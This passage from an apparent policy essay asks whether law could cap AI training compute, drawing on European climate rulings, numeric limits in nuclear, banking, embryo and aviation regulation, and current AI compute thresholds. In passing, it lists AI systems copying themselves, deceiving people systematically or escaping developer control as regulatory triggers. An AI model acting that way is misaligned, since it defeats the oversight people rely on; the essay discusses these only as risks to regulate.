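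So far this resembles the duty to regulate dangerous activities in the Turkish case. The important change is that the Court split the margin of appreciation in two. States have a narrow margin over their commitment to fighting climate change and the aims they set, but a wide margin over the means, including operational choices and policies. The Court justified the narrow margin on the grounds that the threat is grave, the damage could be irreversible, and the States themselves had accepted the goal of carbon neutrality.

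Paragraph 550 of the judgment sets out what the Court will look at. It asks whether the national authorities have had due regard to the need to:

- adopt a timetable for carbon neutrality and a carbon budget for the same period, or "another equivalent method of quantification of future GHG emissions" (GHG stands for greenhouse gas);
- set intermediate targets and pathways that could, in principle, meet the overall goal;
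- provide evidence of whether they are meeting the targets;
- keep the targets up to date, using the best available evidence;
- act in good time and consistently.

The Court added that it would assess these points as a whole, so failing one would not necessarily put a State in breach.

Switzerland failed on several points. Its law required a 20 percent cut by 2020, although a government assessment in 2009 had found that industrialised countries needed to cut by 25 to 40 percent. Switzerland also missed its 20 percent target, with emissions between 2013 and 2020 averaging only about 11 percent below the 1990 level. Voters rejected a new law in a 2021 referendum, and a stopgap covered the years up to 2024. A further law aimed at net zero by 2050, but its intermediate targets began only in 2031. Switzerland therefore had an end date but no legal path for 2025 to 2030, which put it in a similar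 position to the second country in the example.

Switzerland also had no carbon budget. The association had calculated one by dividing the IPCC's estimate of what the world could still emit from 2020 equally among all people. Switzerland could emit another 0.44 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for a 67 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, or 0.33 billion tonnes for an 83 percent chance. If emissions fell by 34 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2040, the country would use up the larger budget in about 2034 and the smaller one in 2030.

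The government answered that there was no established method for working out a national budget, and that its policy was similar to having one anyway. The European Court of Human Rights was not persuaded by either argument. It doubted that an effective climate framework could exist without quantifying national emissions limits, "through a carbon budget or otherwise". It answered the claim about method by citing Germany's Constitutional Court, which had already rejected the argument that a national budget was impossible to determine.

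The Court found a breach of Article 8 by sixteen votes to one. The missing carbon budget was only one of the reasons, so the Court did not have to decide whether it would have been enough alone. But the judges said they had difficulty seeing how a State that had not tried to quantify its remaining budget could be complying, which comes close to requiring States to produce a number.

The Strasbourg Court faulted Switzerland for not working out a number, but did not say what the number should be. It considered the case too complex for a court to prescribe measures, so it left these to Switzerland under the supervision of the other member States. *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Wewerinke-Singh, 2025) contrasts this with *Urgenda*, in which the Dutch courts imposed a figure. The Swiss case is the more promising precedent for AI, because a court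 could in theory tell a government to state its limit without choosing the figure itself.

### Any number, or a fair one?

The judgment left lawyers arguing about how much freedom a State has to set its carbon budget, including whether Switzerland could simply add up the emissions its existing plans allow and call the total its budget.

On a procedural reading of the ruling, a State could more or less choose its own number. The international lawyer Marko Milanović describes the Court's approach as "proceduralist and modest". Chris Hilson took a similar view two days after the ruling, in Verfassungsblog's *The Meaning of Carbon Budget within a Wide Margin of Appreciation* (2024). He thinks the Court probably wanted States to keep proper accounts of goals they set for themselves, because it linked the budget to their wide margin of appreciation. Ole Pedersen also believes that each State may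 decide its own fair share.

The wording gives them some support. The authorities need only have "due regard" to the five points and can use an equivalent to a budget, and the Court prescribes no formula for calculating one. Dividing the world's budget also involves moral choices that judges may prefer to avoid. Swissinfo's *Swiss climate verdict* lists some of the considerations, such as population, past emissions and a country's ability to cut. The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoids the problem by letting each country decide what share is fair.

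Others read the judgment as setting a substantive rule. Christina Eckes, Gerd Winter and the national human rights institutions of Norway, the Netherlands and Switzerland conclude that a State must calculate its budget as a fair share of what the world can still emit within 1.5°C. Their best evidence is how the Court handled the Swiss defence. Before the hearing, the judges asked both sides how to assess each State's fair share. In the judgment, they observed that Switzerland's plans would exceed "even" an equal share per person. The word "even" suggests they thought equal shares were generous to a rich country. A carbon budget also looks much more like an aim than a means, so one would expect the narrow margin to apply to it.

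A purely procedural duty seems to have little point here, because a budget that a government gets by adding up its own plans can never show that those plans are inadequate. But the fair-share reading has a serious practical problem, which Bluwstein (2026) sets out in *The trouble with carbon budgets, offsets and removals in climate litigation*. On a fair-share calculation, Switzerland has already used up its whole budget and owes the rest of the world a carbon debt. With equal shares per person it has a little left, but staying within that would require faster emissions cuts than the pandemic lockdowns produced. The European Union's scientific advisers on climate ran into the same difficulty in 2023. Equal shares left the Union at most 27 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards, and most of the other methods gave a negative number.

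The Convention does not impose impossible burdens, so the Court is unlikely to order a country to stop emitting overnight. The most defensible reading is probably that a State must set a figure and be able to justify it against the 1.5°C limit, with some freedom in how it calculates its share of global emissions. This is still a prediction, because the Court ruled against Switzerland for having no figure and has not yet ruled on a State whose figure was inadequate.

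The disagreement matters for AI because, under the procedural reading, a similar duty would require a government to announce how much training compute it would allow, but the government could comply by announcing a limit too high to constrain any developer.

### Judge Eicke's objections

Tim Eicke, the British judge, cast the only vote against the finding on Article 8. He agreed that climate change was urgent and that the Swiss courts had wrongly refused to hear the case. But he thought the new right and the new duty had no basis in the Convention's text or in earlier judgments. The member States had repeatedly declined to add a right to a healthy environment to the Convention, and in his view the Court should not have created something similar by interpretation.

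He also objected to the narrow margin. The Court had traditionally left difficult technical subjects to governments, even simpler ones such as aircraft noise. Now it would have to check whether States kept their emissions targets in line with the best available evidence, which he considered it "ill-equipped and ill-suited" to do. He would have gone no further than access to a court and, possibly, the public's access to information. The majority, he wrote, had "tried to run before it could walk". He worried that governments would spend their time on litigation about climate measures instead of negotiating and adopting them.

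Wewerinke-Singh replies that the Court showed restraint by not dictating a target. This answers part of the complaint, since elected politicians still choose the figure and the policies. It does not answer the objection about where the duty comes from, and it does little to answer the one about expertise, because a court reviewing a government's number must understand enough of the science to tell a reasonable number from a convenient one. On climate change, the judges could rely on IPCC reports, which both parties accepted. A judge with Eicke's doubts would have stronger grounds for them in a case about AI, where experts disagree about whether the worst danger exists.

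### What later rulings added

Darian Pavli, one of the Court's judges, noted in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026) that the Court had not issued a second ruling on the merits of a country's climate obligations. Questions about each country's fair share, and how to calculate it, had not yet reached the Court. National courts have begun to deal with them, including a Dutch court in a case about the Caribbean island of Bonaire.

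In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in October 2025, environmental groups and young activists challenged licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. They lost because Norway could still examine the climate effects before approving any production. But the Court said that this examination must estimate the expected emissions, including those from burning the fuel abroad. This duty differs from a numeric limit because the authorities must take the estimate into account, but no particular result automatically forbids the project. An AI equivalent would require the authorities to estimate a training run's compute and risks before approving it, which a licensing system could do without any cap.

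*Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria* is less favourable to a cap. The applicants wanted Austria to ban the sale of fossil fuels. Pavli's Verfassungsblog article explains that the Court found no Convention right to a particular set of climate measures. He connects this with the wide margin States have in choosing means, since the Court looks mainly at a country's overall progress. A ban on selling petrol and a ban on large training runs are both government restrictions on private companies. If the State is free to reject the first, it is probably free to reject the second, and the climate cases would then support at most a national target or budget from which a cap might follow.

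In July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave its advisory opinion on climate change. It treated 1.5°C as the primary temperature goal States had agreed on. It also said that each country's plan under the Paris Agreement must reflect its highest possible ambition and be capable of making an adequate contribution to that goal. This supports the idea that a State may not pick just any target. The opinion is not binding, though, and it assigns no country an emissions budget or percentage cut.

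Pavli sees a difference of emphasis between the courts. The International Court and the other international tribunals that gave climate opinions tended to describe a duty of due diligence, which a State fulfils by making a proper effort. The Strasbourg court's demand that each State reach net neutrality by about 2050 is closer to a duty to achieve a result. He thinks poorer countries might get more time, because the Strasbourg court included the words "in principle".

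### Three conditions for a number

No court has listed the conditions under which judges may require a number. But the Dutch and Swiss cases shared three features, and either ruling is hard to imagine without them.

First, governments and scientists had already agreed on a limit for acceptable warming, initially 2°C and later 1.5°C. The limit is partly a political choice, because the damage grows with every tenth of a degree, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands acknowledged that serious danger might begin at a lower temperature. But both parties in the Dutch case accepted the limit, which mattered more than its precision because the judges then didn't have to decide how much danger a society should tolerate. Governments have no comparable agreement on AI. Many accept that it could cause a catastrophe, but no treaty sets a maximum acceptable probability.

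The judges also had a known relation between emissions and harm. Warming rises roughly in line with total emissions, and a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from. Scientists can therefore convert a temperature limit into a global emissions total, and States can argue about how to divide it. In the Swiss case the calculation included the uncertainty, so the association could offer one budget for a 67 percent chance of success and a smaller one for 83 percent. Nobody can currently do such a calculation for training compute. Heim and Koessler's chain of correlations gives no way to work out how much safer the world would be with a cap of 10^26 FLOP than with one of 10^27.

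Finally, the States had made commitments of their own. The Netherlands had once pursued a 30 percent cut and had joined in conference decisions that endorsed the 25 to 40 percent range. Switzerland had promised to halve its emissions by 2030 and to follow the science on 1.5°C. These commitments made it much easier for judges to answer the charge that they were making policy, because they could compare each government's conduct with aims it had already accepted. This gives governments an awkward incentive to promise nothing, although that would not fully protect them, because the Dutch judges also relied on the consensus among other States. On AI, a claimant would have trouble finding either a national commitment or an international consensus to rely on. In his statement to the UN, for example, Oliver Dowden named no level of risk that Britain would accept and no date for reaching it.

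## Numeric limits in other fields of regulation

Regulators in other fields have often had to set a binding number without a relationship as exact as the one between emissions and warming to base it on. The six numbers below restrict activities that governments considered dangerous or morally contested, and each has existed long enough to show how people respond to it.

| Field | The number | What it measures | Who must comply | Who can change it |
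|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | 1 millisievert a year for the public, 20 for workers | The dose one person receives | Nuclear plants, hospitals, laboratories | National lawmakers and regulators, usually on expert advice |
| Uranium enrichment | 3.67 percent | The share of uranium-235 | Iran | The parties to the 2015 agreement |
| Nuclear testing | 150 kilotons | The yield of an underground explosion | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | The two States |
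| Banking | 8 percent | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks, through national law | The Basel Committee and national regulators |
| Embryo research | 14 days | The age of the embryo | Researchers | National legislatures |
| Aircraft design | One in a billion per flight hour | The calculated probability of a catastrophic failure | Manufacturers | Aviation regulators |

Unlike the other limits, which are maximums, the bank rule is a minimum, but it can be restated as a maximum. If capital must be at least 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, those assets may not exceed 12.5 times the capital.

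### Radiation doses

A millisievert (mSv) is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for how much biological damage each kind of radiation does. A whole-body CT scan gives about 10 mSv. Most national limits follow the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists. According to *Dose limits*, a page in its online guide, ICRPaedia, the ICRP's limit for workers is an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year, and the limit for the public is 1 mSv a year.

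The public limit is binding in the European Union under *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013), which applies it to the sum of a person's exposures from all authorised practices. The limit therefore works partly as a budget shared between practices, so two nuclear plants near the same village may not each give the villagers 1 mSv.

Some radiation injuries, such as skin burns, occur only above a certain dose, so a regulator can set the limit safely below it. For cancer, regulators assume that the extra risk is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero, an assumption called the linear no-threshold model. About 40 percent of Americans develop cancer at some point anyway, so researchers can hardly detect the small increase that a low dose might cause. Under this model no dose is entirely safe, so regulators cannot choose a limit on scientific grounds alone.

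The commission had to make a judgement instead. The Health Physics Society's *What is the basis for the ICRP limit for a member of the public* (2010) explains that the commission estimated how several possible lifetime doses would affect a worker's chance of dying and life expectancy. It decided that about 1,000 mSv over a working life was tolerable, meaning just short of unacceptable. Spread over roughly 50 years, that is 20 mSv a year.

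When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised its rules in 1991, it kept the limit for workers at 50 mSv a year, although the ICRP was then lowering its recommendation to 20. The NRC's limit was meant to make a radiation worker's risk of fatal cancer roughly equal to the risk of death in other industries. In 2012 the NRC's staff wanted to start preparing for a lower limit, but the commissioners refused. The two expert bodies' limits have differed by a factor of two and a half for 35 years, although both bodies had much the same evidence.

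Both figures were meant to be used with a further duty, under which operators must keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA) even when they are already below the limit. In a draft of its later recommendations, the ICRP said that limits and this kind of effort had together led to a general fall in doses to workers and the public.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep its dose limits and drop ALARA, after President Trump ordered it to reconsider the principle. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to telling drivers on a road with a 55-mile-an-hour limit to go as slowly as they reasonably can. WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes a radiation physicist, Emily Caffrey, who agrees that "reasonable" is too vague and would prefer a number. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, says that ALARA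 may be imperfect but has kept doses very low, and that dropping it would remove a reason for companies to keep them low.

The NRC does not expect doses to rise towards the limit. It points out that work in areas of high radiation is slow and expensive, and the industry's trade association promises to keep reducing doses, according to WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). The NRC may be right about existing plants, but Pappas (2026) warns in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people living near nuclear facilities could receive more radiation than they do now. The proposal would also let some workers receive 100 mSv in one year, provided they stayed below 250 mSv over five years.

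The NRC, the agency that complained most about vagueness, considered relying on a simple "go/no-go" limit with few precautions below it. It rejected the idea because nobody has found a dose below which radiation causes no cancer. According to the research it cites, any such dose would be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of what an American worker may receive in a year. The proposal therefore replaces ALARA with a series of lower doses at which extra protective measures begin. A compute cap would need something similar, because otherwise a developer just below the cap could be as careless as it liked.

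Governments also relax dose limits in emergencies. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan raised the limit for emergency workers from 100 to 250 mSv, and six workers still exceeded it.

### Uranium enrichment

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and weapons designers want about 90 percent. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with six world powers, Iran promised not to enrich uranium above 3.67 percent for 15 years. It also agreed to limit its stockpile to 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process.

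The percentage is a precursor, because uranium at 4 percent harms nobody and cannot make a bomb. It was also partly conventional, since a limit of 3.5 or 4 percent would have allowed much the same reactor fuel. And it gives a misleading impression of distance. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work:

separative work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

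P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed, and the lowercase letters are their shares of uranium-235. If the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, uranium enriched to 3.67 percent has already undergone about 64 percent of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade material. That share rises to 90 percent for uranium enriched to 20 percent, and 98 percent for uranium enriched to 60 percent.

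This is why the stockpile limit mattered. The permitted 300 kilograms of gas contained about 203 kilograms of uranium, which would have yielded less than 8 kilograms enriched to 90 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount at which a bomb becomes possible. Iran would have needed several times its permitted stock to reach that amount, and inspectors would have had time to notice.

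The agreement failed for political reasons. The United States withdrew in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the main limits. Iran exceeded the stockpile limit and the 3.67 percent enrichment limit in July 2019, then enriched uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and 60 percent that April. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent by mid-June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. UN sanctions returned in September.

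Because the limits were exact, inspectors could confirm each breach quickly and nobody could plausibly deny it. But Iran had accepted the limits in exchange for sanctions relief, and the limits alone gave it little reason to comply once that relief ended.

### The 150-kiloton test limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The limit was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and did not correspond to any physical threshold. It stopped the largest tests but let both countries continue most of their weapons development.

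Compliance was hard to check from a distance. Seismologists measured the magnitude of the shock and converted it into a yield. For the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan a common formula is

magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(yield in kilotons),

which gives a magnitude of about 6.1 for a test exactly at the limit. The rock under the American site in Nevada absorbs more of the signal, so the same explosion registers perhaps 0.35 lower there. An analyst who applied the Nevada conversion to a Soviet test would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or nearly three. A lawful test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440.

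In the 1980s the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty several times. Many seismologists thought the geology explained the readings, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the Soviet record consistent with compliance. That year each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site. A new protocol then provided for on-site measurement of larger tests, and the treaty came into force in December 1990.

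The two governments had foreseen some of the trouble and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because the designers of a bomb cannot predict its yield exactly. Even when a treaty states a limit clearly, the parties may spend a decade accusing each other of breaking it if they have not agreed how to measure compliance.

### Bank capital

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money that its owners would lose before its depositors did. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed that international banks should satisfy

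capital ÷ (each asset × its risk weight, added up) ≥ 8 percent.

The committee cannot make law, so its members had to adopt the rule in their own countries. They negotiated the 8 percent figure rather than deriving it from an agreed probability that a bank would fail. Even so, the rule helped raise the average ratio at large banks in the main industrial countries from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996.

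The risk weights were crude. An ordinary company loan counted at full value, a home mortgage at half, and government bonds from most rich countries at zero. A bank with $8 million of capital could lend $100 million to companies or $200 million to home buyers, and buy those government bonds without limit. The weights also treated safe and risky companies alike, which gave banks a reason to sell their safest loans and keep the riskier ones that paid more interest.

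Under bank capital rules, promises to lend later had a risk weight of zero if they lasted a year or less, so banks offered credit lines of 364 days. Greek government bonds also had a risk weight of zero until private creditors took heavy losses on them in 2012.

From 2004 the committee let large banks calculate many of the risk weights with their own models, so a bank could improve its ratio by choosing a model that produced lower weights. After the financial crisis the committee required better-quality capital and added a **leverage ratio**, a 3 percent minimum calculated without risk weights. It later set a minimum for the results the models could produce.

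If the leverage ratio is the only rule, a bank can easily satisfy it while filling its books with dangerous loans. But those loans make the weighted ratio harder to meet. Two crude measures with different weaknesses have turned out to be harder to evade than one sophisticated measure. Supervisors can also act before a bank fails. Under American law, a bank faces tighter restrictions as its capital falls, and regulators must normally close it within 90 days if its tangible equity drops to 2 percent of its assets.

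### The 14-day rule

The limit on embryo research is the most like a ceiling on AI training of the six, because it restricts the research itself and applies before anyone has a product to sell. Britain's Warnock committee recommended it in 1984, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it law. No licence may allow a researcher to keep an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's future axis. The Act treats the streak as appearing no later than the end of 14 days. Breaking the rule is a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

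The 14-day limit has some biological basis, since an embryo can still split into twins before the primitive streak forms, but the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had proposed 17 days, when the nervous system begins to develop. The committee wanted a limit that researchers and the public could both understand, and counting days is easier than judging a stage of development. Because the harm at issue is moral, an experiment could not have shown that 14 days was the right limit.

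For decades the 14-day rule barely restricted research, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for that long. In 2016 two teams got to 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the rule. Pressure to change it grew soon afterwards. The International Society for Stem Cell Research removed the limit from its list of outright prohibitions in 2021. The Dutch Health Council recommended 28 days in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator backed the same limit in 2024. The British regulator cannot make the change itself, because the 14-day limit is in an Act of Parliament.

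I think the rule was a success before 2016, since it settled a bitter dispute and scientists obeyed it. But it had hardly been tested by then, and many scientists wanted it relaxed as soon as it restricted their work. A compute cap set well above current practice would probably be similarly easy to obey at first.

Researchers have learned to build embryo-like structures from stem cells. These models involve no fertilisation, and the British rule does not clearly cover them, however closely they resemble a real embryo. They have much the same effect as a deliberate workaround, although nobody invented them simply to avoid the law.

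### One in a billion

Aviation regulators require every catastrophic failure condition in a large airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. This requirement works more like a cap on calculated risk than the target it is often called, because it has no deadline and a manufacturer has to meet it before the aircraft is certified.

The European guidance explains where the figure came from. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those resulted from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to be no worse. They then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions:

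10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition.

The aviation limit is the only one of the six numbers that refers directly to the disaster it is meant to prevent, but nobody can measure it. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours, so engineers estimate the probability from component failure rates and assumptions about what pilots will do.

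Those assumptions proved wrong for Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down automatically. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unintended activation and correct it promptly, so its safety analysis classed the failure as less than catastrophic. The one-in-a-billion standard therefore did not apply to the software, and a single faulty sensor could activate it. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. The American regulator then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

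Whatever Boeing's motives, the case shows a weakness in any limit that depends on how a hazard is first classified. A company that can classify a hazard as less severe faces a looser limit, so it doesn't need to falsify the probability.

### Conventional numbers and who may change them

Most of these limits apply to something that comes before the harm, because an inspector can measure enrichment or count days but cannot measure a future war. The aviation standard applies more closely to the harm itself, but people have to argue about its figure.

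Most of the figures were also partly conventional, but this did less harm than one might expect, because people can obey a speed limit of 55 even if 53 would have been just as sensible. Regulators sometimes openly borrow figures written for another purpose. In October 2026 the NRC proposed new quantities of radioactive material that anyone may hold without a licence, and it took them from a table written to decide which containers need a warning label (National Law Review, *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing*, 2026).

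But courts are poorly suited to choosing a number that is a matter of convention. If 14 and 17 days were both reasonable, a judge could hardly hold that a duty to protect people required 14. The Dutch climate judges avoided this difficulty only because governments had already endorsed a range. These precedents are therefore better evidence that a legislature may reasonably set a compute cap than that the law requires it to set one.

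A limit also needs somebody with the power to change it. The Basel Committee could respond to each round of gaming, though it often took years. The embryo limit has been much more rigid. Its supporters consider this a virtue because a moral line serves little purpose if it moves whenever science reaches it. AI changes faster than either field. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, borrows from arms control for its proposed compute cap and would let the head of an international agency make immediate changes to the cap that last 30 days.

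### The argument for precursors

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who works on AI governance, applies this experience to the question of how to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Some campaigners would prohibit any AI that could lead to human extinction. Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, objects that a ban defined by an outcome cannot operate until the outcome has occurred, when no one would be left to enforce it. Hernandez argues that the law should instead prohibit measurable precursors and impose strict liability, so that a company is liable for crossing the line even if it did not mean to.

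She is answering a question TsviBT raised in *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, which is whether a vague definition of AGI is a problem when the law is full of vague definitions. She replies that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. She also expects companies to treat a vague ban as multinationals treat tax law, staying technically within the rules while avoiding perhaps 80 percent of what legislators intended.

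Hernandez does not want compute caps. She thinks policymakers will adopt them if nobody offers a better alternative, and that companies will then optimise to stay under the cap. Her own examples are capabilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically.

Her nuclear examples are less binding than she suggests. She cites 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8 kilograms of plutonium as treaty limits, but the IAEA uses these amounts to decide how quickly its inspectors must detect missing material. Countries may lawfully hold far more under inspection. Her missile figures, a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometre range, come from voluntary export guidelines. The Iranian and 150-kiloton limits would have been better examples.

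The main argument also has a gap, because a ban on AI that "could" cause extinction already targets risk, and a court could in principle apply it before anyone died. The real problem with such a ban is that nobody could reliably tell which systems it covered. A rule can also apply before harm occurs without setting a numeric limit. Hernandez herself cites European data protection law, under which a company can be fined for inadequate security even if no one breaks in. "Adequate" is a broad standard that an authority applies to the facts.

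An AI authority could work like Japan's tax authority. A lawyer working in Tokyo, replying on her page, wrote that the tax authority often penalises companies that stay only just within the law. He said it keeps some of its rules ambiguous and judges a company's overall conduct, including whether it used a loophole in bad faith. It also publishes answers to companies' questions. People take these answers seriously, but the answers do not protect anyone who abuses them. He acknowledged that such a system creates a risk of corruption and instability, but thought the agency's professionalism prevented both.

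Hernandez answered that companies might move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. That is a fair worry, but as he pointed out, any global ban, numeric or not, needs a way to catch offshore projects. The harder question is whether a new AI regulator would have the expertise and independence he assumes in his example.

Another commenter used the American ban on assault weapons to show how a precise rule can fail. The ban listed models and features, and Hernandez praised it for defining what it prohibited. The commenter replied that many of the features were about a rifle's appearance, while some ordinary hunting rifles were more powerful than the prohibited weapons. Limits on magazine size at least plausibly affected how many people a gunman could shoot before reloading. He thought the leaders of the United States and China would have to be frightened enough to publish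 a list of forbidden activities and then forbid any new route to superintelligence that the list had missed.

That proposal combines a precise list with a broad standard, which seems better than either alone. As he acknowledged, it requires more political agreement than exists. Someone else suggested starting with a deliberately overbroad definition and narrowing it as knowledge improves. Hernandez agreed that governments could not wait for a perfect definition.

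She accepted outright the objection that it was too sweeping to say campaigners define AGI only by its outcome, since several proposed bans already limit training compute or the number of chips a person may own. She considers a chip limit imperfect and possible to bypass, but workable.

### Licensing without a decisive number

In some dangerous industries, such as Britain's offshore oil industry, no single number determines whether an activity may proceed. In July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that detailed rules had encouraged companies to focus on complying with each rule and to think too little about how a whole installation might fail.

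Regulations adopted in 1992 require an operator to submit a safety case to the regulator. The operator must identify what could cause a major accident on its particular installation, show how it will control each hazard, and demonstrate that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It may not operate the installation until the regulator accepts the case. Inspectors then check whether the operator does what it promised.

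The regulator's guidance treats a one in 1,000 yearly chance of death as roughly the most any worker should face. But an operator below that figure must still reduce the risk further where it reasonably can, and no limit on platform size or the amount of oil determines whether it has done enough. No accident on a British installation since then has been nearly as severe as Piper Alpha. Technology and company practice improved over the same period, so this record cannot be credited to the safety case alone.

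American reactor licensing similarly includes dose limits and many technical requirements, but the overall test is whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". The agency reviews each design to decide this, and a limit on reactor size could not replace that review.

Licensing of this kind needs a regulator that can find mistakes in a company's argument. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reported in October 2026 that applicants may now reuse evidence from government demonstration reactors, although the NRC says it will still evaluate every commercial project independently. The agency has been losing staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most experienced and that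 "interns and fellows" would replace them. A cap would be easier for an agency short of experienced staff to enforce, since checking a number takes less expertise than judging whether a reactor is safe.

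## Compute and capability numbers in AI law, in force and proposed

Under the main AI laws, a developer may train a model that exceeds the compute threshold, but has to notify a regulator, run tests or publish documents. The table shows these laws as they stood in December 2026.

| Law | Number | What it triggers | Who can change the number | Is anything forbidden merely for exceeding it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
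| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, test, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency reports and incident reports, plus a published safety framework if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million a year | The state legislature | No |
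| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Much the same duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | The state legislature | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Risk assessment and risk management throughout the model's life | The government, by presidential decree | No |

The Act allows for the European presumption being wrong in either direction. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users. It can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but not just because the model used a lot of compute.

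The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) supports this arrangement because AI changes too quickly for a full vote each time. South Korea's government has similar freedom. California's technology department can recommend a new definition each year, but only the legislature can enact it.

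California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It counts the compute used in the original training together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below 10^26 FLOP by moving work to a later stage. It also has a revenue test, which exempts small companies from the heaviest duties. Including this test roughly follows the advice California received from Bommasani and colleagues, who warned against relying on compute alone.

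New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The legislature originally passed a stricter text, which would have forbidden a developer to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law much closer to California's.

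California's earlier bill SB 1047, one of the examples in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. It would similarly have banned their release if they posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In both prohibitions, the number only determined which models were covered, and a standard expressed in words determined which of those a developer could release, so neither was a compute cap.

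The figure of 10^26 FLOP goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers had to report to the federal government on models trained with more compute than that, or with more than 10^23 FLOP if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second also had to report them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws and the Korean decree kept the 10^26 figure.

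### Federal bills and Anthropic's two proposals

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by the start of December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in safety rules for frontier models. Proposals range from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. The firm considers the scope and timing of any statute uncertain with a Republican in the White House. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may move faster.

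Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has made two separate proposals. The first is a draft bill that it gave privately to members of Congress and that *Politico* published on 16 October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill develops a framework Anthropic published in June. The framework applies only to companies with very large models and either AI revenue above $500 million a year or AI research spending above $1 billion a year. The draft bill would require these companies to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and undergo regular outside evaluation.

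The draft would also let the government seek to block a model, but only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk that the model would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington for an order.

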